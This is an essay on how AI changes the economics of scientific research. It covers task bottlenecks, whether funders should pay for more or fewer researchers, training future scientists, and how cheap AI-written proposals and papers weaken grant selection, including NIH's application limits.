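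Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes a present-day equivalent. Capable, a San Francisco startup, announced that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To make the rest fast enough, the company built its own mouse-testing facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

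Blekhman's conclusion that the speed came from reorganizing the laboratory is slightly overstated, because fast testing is worth less without a steady supply of good designs, but Jones's model supports the main point. In the worked budget, making the machines twice as good raises progress by 23%, while making people twice as productive at the other half of the tasks raises it by 54%. Spending on faster approvals or a shared animal facility could easily help a laboratory more than a better AI model would.

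### What is left for human judgment

Most research has an order that Jones's tasks lack. In a chapter with the same title as Google's study, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (*AI in Science*, March 2026) divide research into four stages and argue that each still needs human judgment.

| Stage | What AI can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a question | Spot patterns and anomalies in large datasets | Which ones matter |
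| Forming an idea | Combine ideas from a huge literature | Which combinations make sense |
| Designing something to test | Rank molecules, materials or proofs | How to trade off goals such as safety and effectiveness |
| Testing | Analyze data and run some experiments with robots | Whether a result is real or a fault of the method |

One of their examples is a study of American judges by Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan. An algorithm learned to use defendants' photographs to predict which of them judges would jail before trial, but nobody could tell which features it was using. The researchers had it alter the photographs to make release more likely, then asked people to describe the difference. People said the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller. The researchers needed these descriptions to turn the pattern the algorithm had found into a hypothesis.

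The stage at which AI helps affects how many people a laboratory needs. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of finding a good question each month and a 20% chance of turning a question into a workable idea. One in ten designs passes its test, and a scientist can run one test a month. The team needs ten scientists to be ready to test a new idea, and it can expect a success about every ten months.

If AI doubles the share of designs that pass, the team needs five scientists instead of ten, and successes come as often as before. If AI doubles the chance of a workable idea, the team still needs ten scientists but succeeds every five months instead of every ten. Output per scientist doubles in both cases. A funder could halve the salary bill in the first case, but doing so in the second would lose half of the benefit.

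The four stages multiply in this model, so a tenfold improvement in any one raises output per scientist tenfold, at least until a probability reaches 100%. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl discuss bottlenecks at length, but the bottlenecks in their equation are much weaker than Jones's.

They also cite research on laboratories that specialized in protein structures. After DeepMind released AlphaFold, these laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. This fits Jones's case in which a machine gets better at a fixed set of tasks, though the evidence covers only one tool in one field.

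The chapter assumes that human judgment is needed, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect this to hold for roughly ten years. Their own evidence makes that look optimistic. They discuss a set of visual puzzles called ARC, which people can solve after seeing two or three examples. At the start of 2024 leading models got about 9% right, and by the end of that year a specialized system got 87.5%. The puzzles' designers released a harder version in 2025, and AI scores fell to a few percent, but by January 2026 the best had reached 54%, compared with 60% for an individual person. They expected the gap to narrow further but thought some gap would remain across the wide range of things people judge well.

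Even if people keep the final say, AI may do most of the work. A scientist who spends an hour judging a hundred AI-written proposals needs far less paid time than someone who writes them. The effect on salaries depends on how long the judging takes and how many people can do it well.

The chapter's separate model of skills suggests that as AI becomes able to help with more tasks, the pay gap between scientists who know how to use it and those who don't will widen. Training more people in AI narrows this gap. It also increases the total benefit, because people who can use the tools then do more of the work.

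### Mathematics: almost all thought

Jones expects the largest effects in fields where nearly every task is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's stages help explain why. Testing in mathematics means checking a proof, which a program such as Lean can do automatically once someone has written the proof in its language. Testing in medicine may require a trial that takes years.

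Suppose mathematicians working without machines resolve one famous open problem a year, and AI raises this to 100 on the same budget. In Jones's model with θ = −1, machines would have to do at least 90% of the work to achieve this, however good they were.

That calculation depends on the budget staying the same. If an AI company supplied the computing for free, calculating progress per dollar would require knowing what the computing cost.

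A count of famous problems also wouldn't measure how quickly mathematicians find new questions or how long they need to understand the answers. Those tasks could be the next bottleneck, and they affect mathematicians' careers and what they should be paid to do.

### Theoretical physics: calculations and ideas

Work in theoretical physics is also mostly thinking, but only some of that thinking is calculation. Suppose a calculation with a well-defined answer takes an expert a day, and an AI can do it for $3.

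If the expert's day costs $800, the AI is about 270 times as cost-effective at this task. Suppose also that such calculations are half of a theorist's work, and that people used to do all of it. At θ = −1, handing the calculations to AI would make progress about 3.6 times as fast, and salaries would still take 94% of the budget. Even if the AI did the calculations for free, progress would be only 4 times as fast.

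The result depends much more on the share of the work that consists of well-defined calculations than on whether each calculation costs $3 or 30 cents. If the share were 80%, the speed-up would be about 16. Somebody still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl thought in March 2026 that AI was much weaker at this than at calculating.

### Biomedicine: waiting for cells, mice and people

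AI has also become good at some of the thinking in biomedical research. Blekhman describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, that can review literature and develop hypotheses in hours, work that would take a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness.

But these tasks seldom determine how long a biomedical project takes. Blekhman lists what does:

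- Grants take 12 to 18 months from application to award, and most proposals need to be revised and submitted again.
- Recruiting participants for a clinical study takes years.
- Cells have to grow, and mice with the right genes take many months to breed. Some have to grow old before they show anything useful.
- Ethics committees, biosafety officers and university lawyers each need months to approve their part.

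Suppose reading and forming hypotheses takes three months of a five-year project, or 5% of the time. If AI does this work 100 times faster, the project still takes about four years and nine months. Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part used to take, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law.

Jones's model measures progress per dollar instead of time, and one can change without the other. A laboratory can't make a mouse age faster by spending more, but it can use the money AI saves to run more experiments at once. A field could then make more discoveries each year even if each one took as long as before. This works only where laboratories have room for more mice and can find more patients.

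AI can also reduce how many slow experiments a discovery takes. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 compounds a year. If AI raises the chance that each tested compound works from 1% to 5%, the laboratory can expect a success every year instead of every five years, with the same staff and equipment. It gains nothing from an AI that only suggests 1,000 compounds instead of 100, because it can still test only 20. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect the largest gains in biology to come from this kind of better selection. However, a compound that works in a laboratory dish is still at the start of drug development, and later failures in patients could remove much of the gain.

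Several of the delays on Blekhman's list are administrative. Funders could answer applications faster, and universities could simplify their contracts and approvals. Blekhman argues that a grant decision within four weeks would save far more time than analyzing a dataset ten times faster.

Slow fields also limit what society gains from fast ones. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because bottlenecks exist between parts of the economy as well as within each research project. If two equally important fields combine in the same way as tasks do at θ = −1, and one speeds up 16-fold while the other speeds up by 20%, their combined progress speeds up only about 2.2-fold. Making the fast field infinitely fast would raise this to 2.4-fold, while doubling the slow field's new speed would raise it to about 4.2-fold.

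## Whether cheaper research calls for fewer salaries or more

A funder who knows how much cheaper research has become still has to decide how much of it to buy. Economists' usual rule is to keep buying until the next result is worth only what it costs. In the earlier example, the cost of a result halves from $100,000 to $50,000, so a funder who used to buy 100 results a year should now keep buying until the next one is worth only $50,000.

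The elasticity of demand determines where that point comes. At an elasticity of 0.5, it comes after 141 results, which cost 71% of the old budget. At 1.5, it comes after 283 results, which cost 141% of the old budget.

Researchers' total pay is this spending multiplied by the share that goes to salaries, and AI can change both. In Benjamin Jones's model, salaries start at 67% of the budget, so a funder with $10 million pays researchers $6.7 million. The next table applies the buying rule to three cases from that model.

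| What happens to the machines | Cost of a result | Total pay, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times better at the same half of the tasks | 46% lower | $6.7 million | $9.1 million | $12.4 million |
| No better, but do 90% of the tasks | 46% lower | $1.3 million | $1.8 million | $2.5 million |
| Both | 94% lower | $1.3 million | $5.3 million | $20.8 million |

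The first two changes make research cheaper by the same amount, but whatever the elasticity, total pay holds steady or rises with one and falls sharply with the other. With both changes, research becomes so cheap that the elasticity matters most, and total pay falls by 80% or triples depending on its value. Economists have no good estimate of this elasticity for research as a whole, so anyone who is sure that AI calls for fewer or more salaries is assuming a value for it.

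### When a legislature sets the budget

Legislatures don't follow this rule. They usually start from last year's budget and argue about how much to change it. Nobody can show them what the next result would be worth.

If the budget stays at $10 million after the cost per result halves, the funder buys 200 results. At an elasticity of 0.5, the 200th result is worth $25,000 but costs $50,000, so some of the money would do more good elsewhere. At an elasticity of 1.5, the 200th result is worth $63,000, which is more than it costs, so the funder should buy more. With a fixed budget, total pay depends only on the salary share, as in the table's column for an elasticity of 1.

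A government can also cut a budget because it expects AI to save money. Denmark's government granted DKK 6.9 billion in November 2025 for four years of research on defense, security and critical technologies. It also told universities to save at least DKK 500 million on administration by 2030. Its consultants, Boston Consulting Group, expect AI to free up 3,900 full-time posts in education and research by 2035.

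Bjarklev (2026), the president of the Technical University of Denmark, objects that researchers will have to do whatever the software can't. Bjarklev adds that Denmark expected to save over DKK 1 billion by moving public mail online, but lost almost a quarter of a billion instead. A university president has an interest in the matter, and the cuts fall on administrators rather than researchers. Still, it is a problem that the government counted the savings before anyone had measured them.

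### Handing the plan to an AI

The most direct argument for fewer salaries comes from the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who builds on a talk by Thore Husfeldt called "The Collapse of the Proof Economy". As Lemire (2026), in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of a grant pays people, mainly graduate students, to carry out a professor's plan.
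2. If the plan is any good, it also works as a prompt, and an AI can carry it out.
3. The AI costs much less than the students.
4. So each grant needs far fewer students.

Some young researchers are aware of the third premise. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes a survey respondent who imagined an administrator choosing between a $40,000-a-year postdoc grant and $2,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The respondent had "no faith in admin to make the right decision".

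The second premise is the weakest, because research plans are rarely complete at the start. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* points out that scientists often begin with a vague question, which becomes precise only once they have data. In neuroscience, even a word like "activity" has several definitions, and the choice between them can change the answer. A student who works with the data every day notices these differences.

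Lemire could reply that the professor can notice them too by using AI, and that AI models keep getting better at this. That is plausible in fields where the work happens on a computer. But students also bring skills their professors lack. The economist David Autor says in NHH's *Students met David Autor* that doctoral students often teach senior colleagues how to use AI in research.

Even if all the premises hold, fewer students per grant doesn't have to mean fewer students in total. Lemire concedes that there may be more human researchers overall if demand for research grows, though he expects them to cover much more ground. But demand would have to grow a lot just to keep the number of students the same. Suppose a program spends $100 million on 100 grants, each with three graduate assistants at $63,480 a year. If each project keeps one assistant and spends $20,000 on AI, a grant costs $893,000.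 The same $100 million pays for 112 grants, and the number of assistants falls from 300 to 112. To keep all 300, the program would need $268 million.

### Doing research only when someone needs it

The economist Joshua Gans questions the case for doing most research in advance. His paper *What will AI do to (p)research?* argues that academics now study questions that might be useful one day, and that nobody ever uses most of the answers. This "presearch" makes sense while research is slow and expensive, because people with a problem can look up an existing answer. If an AI can produce the answer on request, the research can wait until someone needs it.

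Gans tested how much AI had sped up research by using it to write a paper on an old idea about time travel and financial markets. An OpenAI model produced the economic model and the proof in five minutes, and a draft took about an hour. *Economics Letters* accepted the paper after one round of review. Gans deliberately chose a slight topic, so the experiment shows how fast an expert can write a small theoretical paper but is weak evidence about research that needs new data.

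Gans's argument also depends more on speed than on cost. Suppose a piece of research costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of ever being useful. Doing it in advance costs $100,000 for certain. Waiting costs $100,000 only if the need arises, plus whatever society loses during the delay. Working in advance is then worthwhile if

chance of use × loss from waiting > chance of no use × cost of the research

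which means that the loss from waiting has to exceed $1.9 million. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000 but the work takes just as long, a loss of $19,000 is enough. So cheaper research alone is a reason to do *more* of it in advance. Gans is right only where AI also removes most of the wait.

That covers many calculations, and perhaps much of economic theory, but not an experiment on aging mice. Even where an AI can answer in minutes, it may need data that someone collected years before. The Transmitter gives the example of a question about which neurons respond to images, and predicts that asking an AI agent to compute the answer from public data will soon be easier than searching the literature. This works only because laboratories have already recorded the neurons. Research on demand would therefore move advance spending from papers to datasets, which also take people to produce.

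There is also research that nobody would think to request. In late 2024, Marginal Revolution's *The future of the scientist in a world with advanced AI* predicted that "Science as an employment program for scientists" would fall further out of favor, but left open how much this would harm chance discoveries. Gans accepts that some presearch will remain worthwhile and admits having no good answer to the larger problem.

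### Spending more because each dollar does more

The same fall in cost can also be a reason to spend more on research. If research already returns more than it costs, and AI lets each dollar buy more of it, then the next dollar is a better investment than before. In medicine, for example, The Transmitter suggests that cheaper research could make it worthwhile to look for treatments for diseases so rare that nobody would have paid for the work before.

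This argument is somewhat stronger if society was spending too little on research to begin with. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, cites a calculation by Chad Jones and John Williams that the best level of American research could be four times the level of the 1990s. If that were still true, halving the cost of research would justify spending 2.8 times as much as before, even at an elasticity of 0.5. But the estimate is old, and the United States has since raised research spending as a share of national income.

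The main objection to a bigger budget is that there may not be enough people to hire. Romer calculated that raising American research spending by 1% of national income, which was $100 billion at the time, would require about 500,000 more research workers at $200,000 each, including equipment.

The Transmitter uses the history of cloth-making to suggest how demand for people might change. Machines began to spin yarn in the 1760s, which ruined hand spinners. Cheap yarn then brought hand-loom weavers a "golden age" of high demand, until power looms replaced them too in the early 1800s. In this comparison, pure mathematicians are the spinners, and biologists may be the weavers, who would have more work for a while as analysis and ideas get cheaper. The Transmitter says the boom could last "30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks", which shows that historical comparisons are of little use for predicting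 timing.

### When extra money raises pay instead of research

Romer starts from the fact that, if people are the only input, research spending is the number of researchers multiplied by their average wage. If the number of researchers can't rise, extra spending can only raise the wage. One firm or university can use a grant to hire more scientists, but only by hiring them away from another employer.

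Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American wage data. Federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of national income during the defense build-up of 1980 to 1984, and Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that this increase raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Postrel, in *rerouting the pork barrel*, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, got no such raises.

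Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. A program estimated to bring $20 million of benefits would then actually bring $13 million to $15 million. Higher wages also make research more expensive for firms that get no public money, so they do less of it. In medicine, this effect can't have been overwhelming, because extra NIH money led to more private patents.

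More recent data suggest that researchers are still scarce. In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) combined data on American patents from 1970 to 2019 with stock-market estimates of their value. When the payoff in a research field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14%. The increase was 0.17% before 1996 and 0.07% afterward.

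At an elasticity of 0.14, a funder who adds 10% to a field's salary budget gets 1.2% more researchers, and pay rises by 8.7%. A long-lasting increase may attract more researchers than this, because the estimate measures how inventors respond within a field, and people can retrain. The number of research doctorates awarded in the United States each year has grown twelvefold since 1958.

Foreign students accounted for much of the growth in doctorates that Romer saw. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of Americans earning doctorates in natural sciences and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of foreign students earning them doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. A country that revokes foreign researchers' visas makes its supply of researchers less elastic.

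AI might reduce competition for researchers, because a laboratory can buy more computing without hiring anyone away from another laboratory. Romer considered the same argument about computers and laboratory equipment. Equipment was only 5 to 7% of university research spending at the time, so Romer thought a government that wanted more equipment in laboratories should pay for it directly, which would cost much less than subsidizing salaries too.

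Nobody has tested whether AI changes Goolsbee's result, so the next step is an inference. Suppose that the number of researchers is fixed, that laboratories can buy as much AI and other machinery as they like at a constant price, and that the bottlenecks are as strong as Jones estimates for the median field. A 10% larger budget then has these effects:

| Salary share before the increase | Rise in pay | Rise in machine use | Rise in progress |
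|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | none | 0% |
| 91% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| 67% | 12.1% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| 18% | 17.4% | 8.4% | 6.7% |

With salaries taking about two thirds of spending, as they do today, AI does little to strengthen the case for larger budgets in fields that are short of people. Laboratories buy more computing, but this makes the scarce people more valuable, and most of the new money goes to raising their pay. The result changes only when machines do most of the tasks, as in the last row. AI would help even less if a shortage of chips drove up the price of computing.

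### Choosing questions and checking answers

Many researchers argue that experts will remain necessary even if AI does most of the research. Someone has to decide what to study, judge whether the answers are right and train their successors. Experts learn these skills largely by doing research, so a society that wants expert judgment has to keep paying some people to do it, even when an AI could do their projects more cheaply.

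Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that the first of these tasks requires mathematicians to decide what they want from mathematics, instead of asking what will happen to it as if they were spectators. Avigad (2026) adds in *The Future of Mathematics* that people need mathematics to use AI safely and to keep control of their own decisions.

Checking results may be a larger job. The Transmitter warns that thousands of AI agents searching one public dataset would find many chance patterns, and suggests keeping some data private to test the agents' findings. Somebody has to collect and guard those data and decide whether a test supports the claim. Checking is easier in mathematics because a program can verify a formal proof, but that doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

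This argument relies on roles that may be temporary. The Transmitter lists five (direction, refining concepts, experiments, validation and filtering) and predicts that each will last only until AI does it better or readers trust AI more. Choosing questions is the most likely to last, because it depends on what people want, but an AI could become good at predicting that too. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, respond that people must remain responsible for understanding and judging results, whatever AI can do. Advances in AI would not disprove this view, because it concerns who should be accountable.

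This argument still doesn't establish how many people a funder should pay. If checking a result takes 5% of the time it used to take to produce one, the field needs half as many people to get ten times as many results, and 50% more people to get thirty times as many. The argument shows that the number shouldn't fall to zero, but beyond that, the number depends on the elasticity of demand for research.

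### What the theorems were for

David Bessis, a former research mathematician, thinks counting theorems misses what mathematicians were really producing. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he quotes the Fields medalist Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

On this account, the most valuable things mathematicians create are new concepts, but concepts are hard to judge. A proof of a famous conjecture was good evidence of a new concept, since people rarely solved a hard problem without a new way of thinking about it. Universities could therefore encourage new concepts by rewarding theorems. Bessis says his own reputation, for example, rests on proving a well-known conjecture, but he thinks his better work was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. One of those definitions made the proof possible.

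AI breaks the link between proofs and concepts if it can prove a theorem without producing a concept that people can use. In spring 2026, Bessis imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with two million lines of code. *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a talk he gave on the subject in Paris on November 18. Two days later, Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof.

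If Bessis is right, theorems that are easy to produce make it harder to tell who is supplying what the public was paying for, but they don't reduce the need for it. For example, one respondent to the survey of young mathematicians described an AI-generated paper on their topic, with an unreadable main theorem that none of its human authors could explain. The respondent's own project stalled for several weeks as a result. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, expected a collection of OpenAI's proofs to be correct, but didn't know whether they would help anyone understand the subject.

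In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but objects to protecting a familiar way of working. If an AI could also find the right concepts and explain them well, researchers would have no special claim to be paid for that work. Some young mathematicians already use AI for explanations. One wrote that it helps them understand papers much faster because they no longer have to wait for a meeting with their advisor.

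Somebody still has to understand the results, and that takes time even with a perfect teacher. This matters most in pure mathematics, where few theorems have an immediate use and understanding is most of the benefit. It matters less in medicine. A drug that works is worth having even if nobody knows why, so Bessis's argument gives a health agency little reason to keep its salary budget.

### When companies give the results away

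Public funding exists partly because firms don't pay for enough research that benefits others. In mathematics, AI companies have started to pay for such research. OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in October 2026. Together with Juhász's view that it doesn't matter who makes a discovery, this supports a further argument for spending less, which is that public money should go to things firms don't already supply free.

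The buying rule supports this up to a point. If a funder wants 141 results and a company publishes 41 of them for free, the funder should buy only the other 100. But the free results may make other work more valuable. Somebody has to explain them, connect them to the rest of the field and teach them, and a company that wants to show what its model can do has little reason to pay for that. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) lists such tasks for mathematicians, including interpreting AI results and repairing errors in the existing literature.

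AI companies may also stop giving away their results. Brandenberger and colleagues describe mathematics as a new benchmark for these companies, and Bessis thinks they invested so heavily in it because "solving" mathematics would impress the public and investors. Once the models can solve nearly everything, another solution will impress nobody. A firm could then charge for its results, keep them secret or move on to another field.

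If companies lose interest in giving away mathematical results, governments can restore funding in a year, but training mathematicians takes much longer. A sensible funder would therefore stop paying for the particular results that companies give away, but keep enough experts to use those results and to take over if needed. This would change what many mathematicians do all day much more than it would change how many of them the public pays.

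### What has happened to jobs so far

The best evidence on young mathematicians' plans comes from a survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, three mathematicians at MIT. It drew 268 responses from graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8, 2026. About 85% were graduate students. Of the 266 who answered a question about their chance of staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said it had fallen over the previous couple of months.

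That number counts only the direction of the change, so someone whose chance fell from 90% to 89% counts as much as someone who decided to leave. The researchers spread the survey through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and they warn against treating it as rigorous data. The question didn't mention AI. Most people were probably thinking of it because the survey was about AI, but the federal funding cuts may also have affected American respondents' answers. On the other hand, nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions on October 6, so later answers might have been gloomier.

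In written answers, some respondents feared that universities would use AI as a reason to hire fewer professors. Another found it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise because keeping up with AI takes more of them. One said they might prefer to leave if mathematics came to mean using AI as much as possible, because they would enjoy that work less. Higher pay would do little to change this. Of the respondents with an AI subscription, 62% paid for at least some of it themselves, so part of the cost of AI in research doesn't appear in any research budget.

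In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, Devic describes choosing not to take a postdoc after a doctorate in theoretical computer science, partly because academic papers are losing their value as a currency. This is only one person's decision, and figures on student places can't yet show whether others are making similar ones, because the 15% fall in doctoral admissions at major American research universities coincided with the funding cuts. The smaller number of junior scientists on papers that use AI is also hard to interpret, since those projects may have needed fewer people anyway.

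In AI research itself, universities can't afford the people they want. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reports that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. One year of that pay would cover the annual federal stipends of about 985 new postdocs. The essay also cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations.

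The comparison is between two extremes and doesn't include absolute rates. If one veteran in 2,000 leaves each year, for example, one in 20 of the young stars does. Even a loss of that size would matter, because these are the people universities would otherwise promote. This is also Romer's problem, with companies instead of the government bidding for researchers. When companies with far more money compete for a fixed group of people, a university grant buys less of their time. AI can therefore make research tasks cheaper while making some researchers more expensive.

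Schneier and Sanders want universities to raise pay for graduate students and postdocs and limit its growth for famous professors, rather than join the bidding. They note that research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. That difference can help a university compete with an ordinary industry salary, but not with $250 million. Their proposal makes most sense for students and postdocs, who are choosing between careers and may be swayed by a few thousand dollars.

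### Where senior researchers would come from

If laboratories cut junior posts because AI does junior work, they may eventually run out of people who can do senior work. *The Industrialization of Research* asks, "Who trains the next generation of scientists when AI does the science?" Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports a fear that without change there will be no more mathematics in 50 years.

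A junior researcher's work produces a result and also trains the researcher. One respondent to a survey of mathematicians got a first paper by doing simple but tedious calculations for an older student, who then became the respondent's mentor. An AI could now do those calculations, but the respondent would still give such projects to students because that is how they learn.

A laboratory has little reason of its own to hire students just to train them. Suppose a student costs $63,000 a year and does work that an AI could do for $5,000. By hiring the student, the laboratory pays an extra $58,000 for training. Even if that training is worth $100,000 to society, most of the benefit goes to the student and to later employers. Training used to come at no extra cost with the work students were hired to do, but now somebody has to pay for it.

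How bad the shortage gets depends on how many student places a field cuts. Suppose a field has 1,000 senior researchers who each work for 30 years, so about 33 retire each year. If 167 students start a doctorate each year, about one in five eventually gets a senior post. Halving the student places would still leave 83 starting each year, more than enough to fill 33 posts. Many fields train far more people than they promote, so they could cut quite a few places without running short of senior researchers.

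If student places are cut by 90%, by contrast, only 17 people start each year. Even if all of them succeed, they replace just half of those who retire. If it takes ten years to go from new student to senior researcher, the cut doesn't affect the number of senior researchers for the first ten years. After 20 years the field has about 830 senior researchers and is still shrinking, and restoring the student places would take another ten years to help.

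The students who remain may also learn less. One respondent wrote that letting AI digest papers makes it harder to work through the next one unaided. Another said that students build intuition by exploring dead ends, not by reading finished proofs. Others found AI as helpful as their advisor. These are impressions from people still in training, and nobody will know for years which of them become good senior researchers.

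Whether to pay for training also depends on how long human judgment stays valuable. If AI can choose questions and check answers better than any expert within ten years, a student who starts today may finish with skills nobody needs. In the invented field, keeping two students for every senior post that opens up would mean supporting about 400 students for $25 million a year, or 14% of what 1,000 full professors at American doctoral universities earn. The field would waste that money if AI did take over, but stopping training would be a bigger mistake if it didn't, because producing an experienced researcher takes at least ten years, whatever the budget.

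Romer's 2001 proposals suggest how a government could pay for this. He proposed increasing the supply of scientists directly, through training grants to universities and better-funded fellowships for graduate students. A fellowship pays for a student's training whether or not a professor has work for the student, so this funding would survive the loss of junior tasks, unlike funding from a project grant.

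It could also train people for jobs that no longer exist. Romer found that students knew little about this risk even then. An assistant asked 60 leading graduate programs in science and engineering for information, and none sent figures on graduates' earnings, while seven of ten business schools did. Publishing what happens to each program's graduates would be cheap and would let students judge whether the field still needs them.

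## How to choose whom to fund when papers and proposals are cheap

Most funders choose whom to fund by reading proposals and looking at applicants' published papers. LLMs have made both much easier to produce, so a polished proposal or a long list of papers is now weaker evidence that an applicant is good at research.

### Proposals as costly signals

Economists call an action a costly signal if it shows something about the people who take it, because the same action wouldn't pay for anybody else. Michael Spence introduced the idea to economics in 1973 to explain why people earn degrees in subjects they will probably never use. Finishing the degree shows employers that they were able to. A grant proposal works in the same way when

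cost to a strong researcher < expected reward < cost to a weak researcher

where the expected reward is the value of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning one.

A hypothetical field has 100 strong researchers, 300 weak ones and 50 grants. Each researcher values a grant at 400 hours of work. A presentable proposal takes a strong researcher 100 hours to write and a weak one 300. Reviewers can tell only whether a proposal is presentable, so they pick at random among those that are. Each proposal takes them six hours to read.

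| | Before AI | AI halves both costs | AI does nearly all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per proposal, strong researcher | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Hours per proposal, weak researcher | 300 | 150 | 20 |
| Strong applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weak applicants | 0 | 33 | 300 |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of grants that go to strong researchers | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Total hours of writing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
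| Total hours of reading | 600 | 800 | 2,400 |

Before AI, a strong applicant spends 100 hours for an expected reward worth 200 hours. A weak researcher would need 300 hours for the same reward, and so doesn't apply. When AI halves the hours needed, weak researchers apply until the falling chance of winning reduces the expected reward to 150 hours, which is the time they now need to apply. When AI does nearly all the work, even a one-in-eight chance is worth the effort, and everyone applies.

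AI saves the field almost no time in this example, because more researchers apply when proposals take less work. In the middle column, the funder could get the old result back by asking for proposals that take twice as much work, but that would also bring back the old workload. In the last column, longer proposals wouldn't help, because they would take strong and weak researchers the same amount of work.

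*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) makes this distinction in general terms. It uses "mental proof" for any visible action that certifies something about a person's mind, such as a sincere apology or a well-informed job application. If AI makes the action take the same effort for everyone, the action no longer certifies anything. If AI halves the effort each person needs, the action still works as a signal, but only for smaller rewards.

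Daniel Lemire thinks that papers have already lost their value as a signal. *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* (Lemire, 2026) reports that weekly submissions to the journal Lemire edits were low through the spring and then rose sharply, to a peak of 112. Lemire's AI agents write entire papers, with plots and tables, and could easily produce one every other day. *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* (Lemire, 2026) extends the point to doctorates, saying that someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics thesis in a few weeks. In *Can AI replace social science researchers*, the political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that the journal article is "probably dead" as the main unit of academic work.

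One journal's submissions are weak evidence about publishing as a whole, although *Organization Science* had a similar rise. The argument also applies more to papers as evidence of effort than to their content. A correct proof or a new dataset is still valuable, whether a person or an AI wrote the paper. But a grant committee wants to know whether the author can do it again, and the paper used to be good evidence of that.

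Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, replies that paper counts and journal prestige were poor measures of scientific contribution long before LLMs. Committees should instead ask what a study tested and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. That standard is right, but someone has to read the studies to apply it, and the table suggests there will be more to read.

### Who loses when the signal fails

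Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the greatest harm to fall on people without strong institutions behind them, such as a student in a developing country with no working system of accreditation. A thoughtful email to a professor abroad used to prove the student's ability and motivation. Now that anybody can generate one, the professor has little reason to take notice, while a student from a famous university can still point to the university. A grant committee that stops trusting proposals will probably also fall back on names it knows.

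Some researchers, however, gain when AI makes proposals easier to write. A strong researcher who writes English slowly might have needed 300 hours for a proposal, and the old system would have treated them as weak. Wojtowicz and DeDeo, following Spence, accept that people are sometimes better off without a signal, depending on what replaces it.

They also describe a second kind of mental proof, which computer scientists call a proof of knowledge. The examiner asks questions that only someone with the knowledge could answer, and follows up on the replies. Funders can do this by interviewing applicants, as the European Research Council does with its finalists. Having three reviewers interview each of the 400 applicants in the last column for half an hour would take 600 reviewer-hours, a quarter of the time they spend reading. Interviews have their own bias toward confident speakers, and they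 prove little if an AI is feeding the applicant answers off camera.

### Limits on applications and on AI

NIH was one of the first large funders to act. In a notice dated July 30, 2025, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had let some principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects, submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It announced two rules, which took effect that September:

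- NIH accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator. Training and conference grants don't count.
- NIH won't consider applications that AI has "substantially developed", in whole or in any section. If it detects AI after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct inquiry, withhold future awards or end the grant.

NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) still allows applicants to use AI for limited help with paperwork but bars reviewers from using it for their critiques. Both rules remained in force in June 2026, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. UCSF now requires investigators to certify that each application is their own original work.

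The limit of six applications prevents extreme cases but does little to reduce the total. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. If the average applicant sends two a year and that 1.3% would have sent ten each, the limit cuts the total by less than 3%. If AI leads everyone else to send three instead of two, the total rises by nearly half without anyone exceeding the limit.

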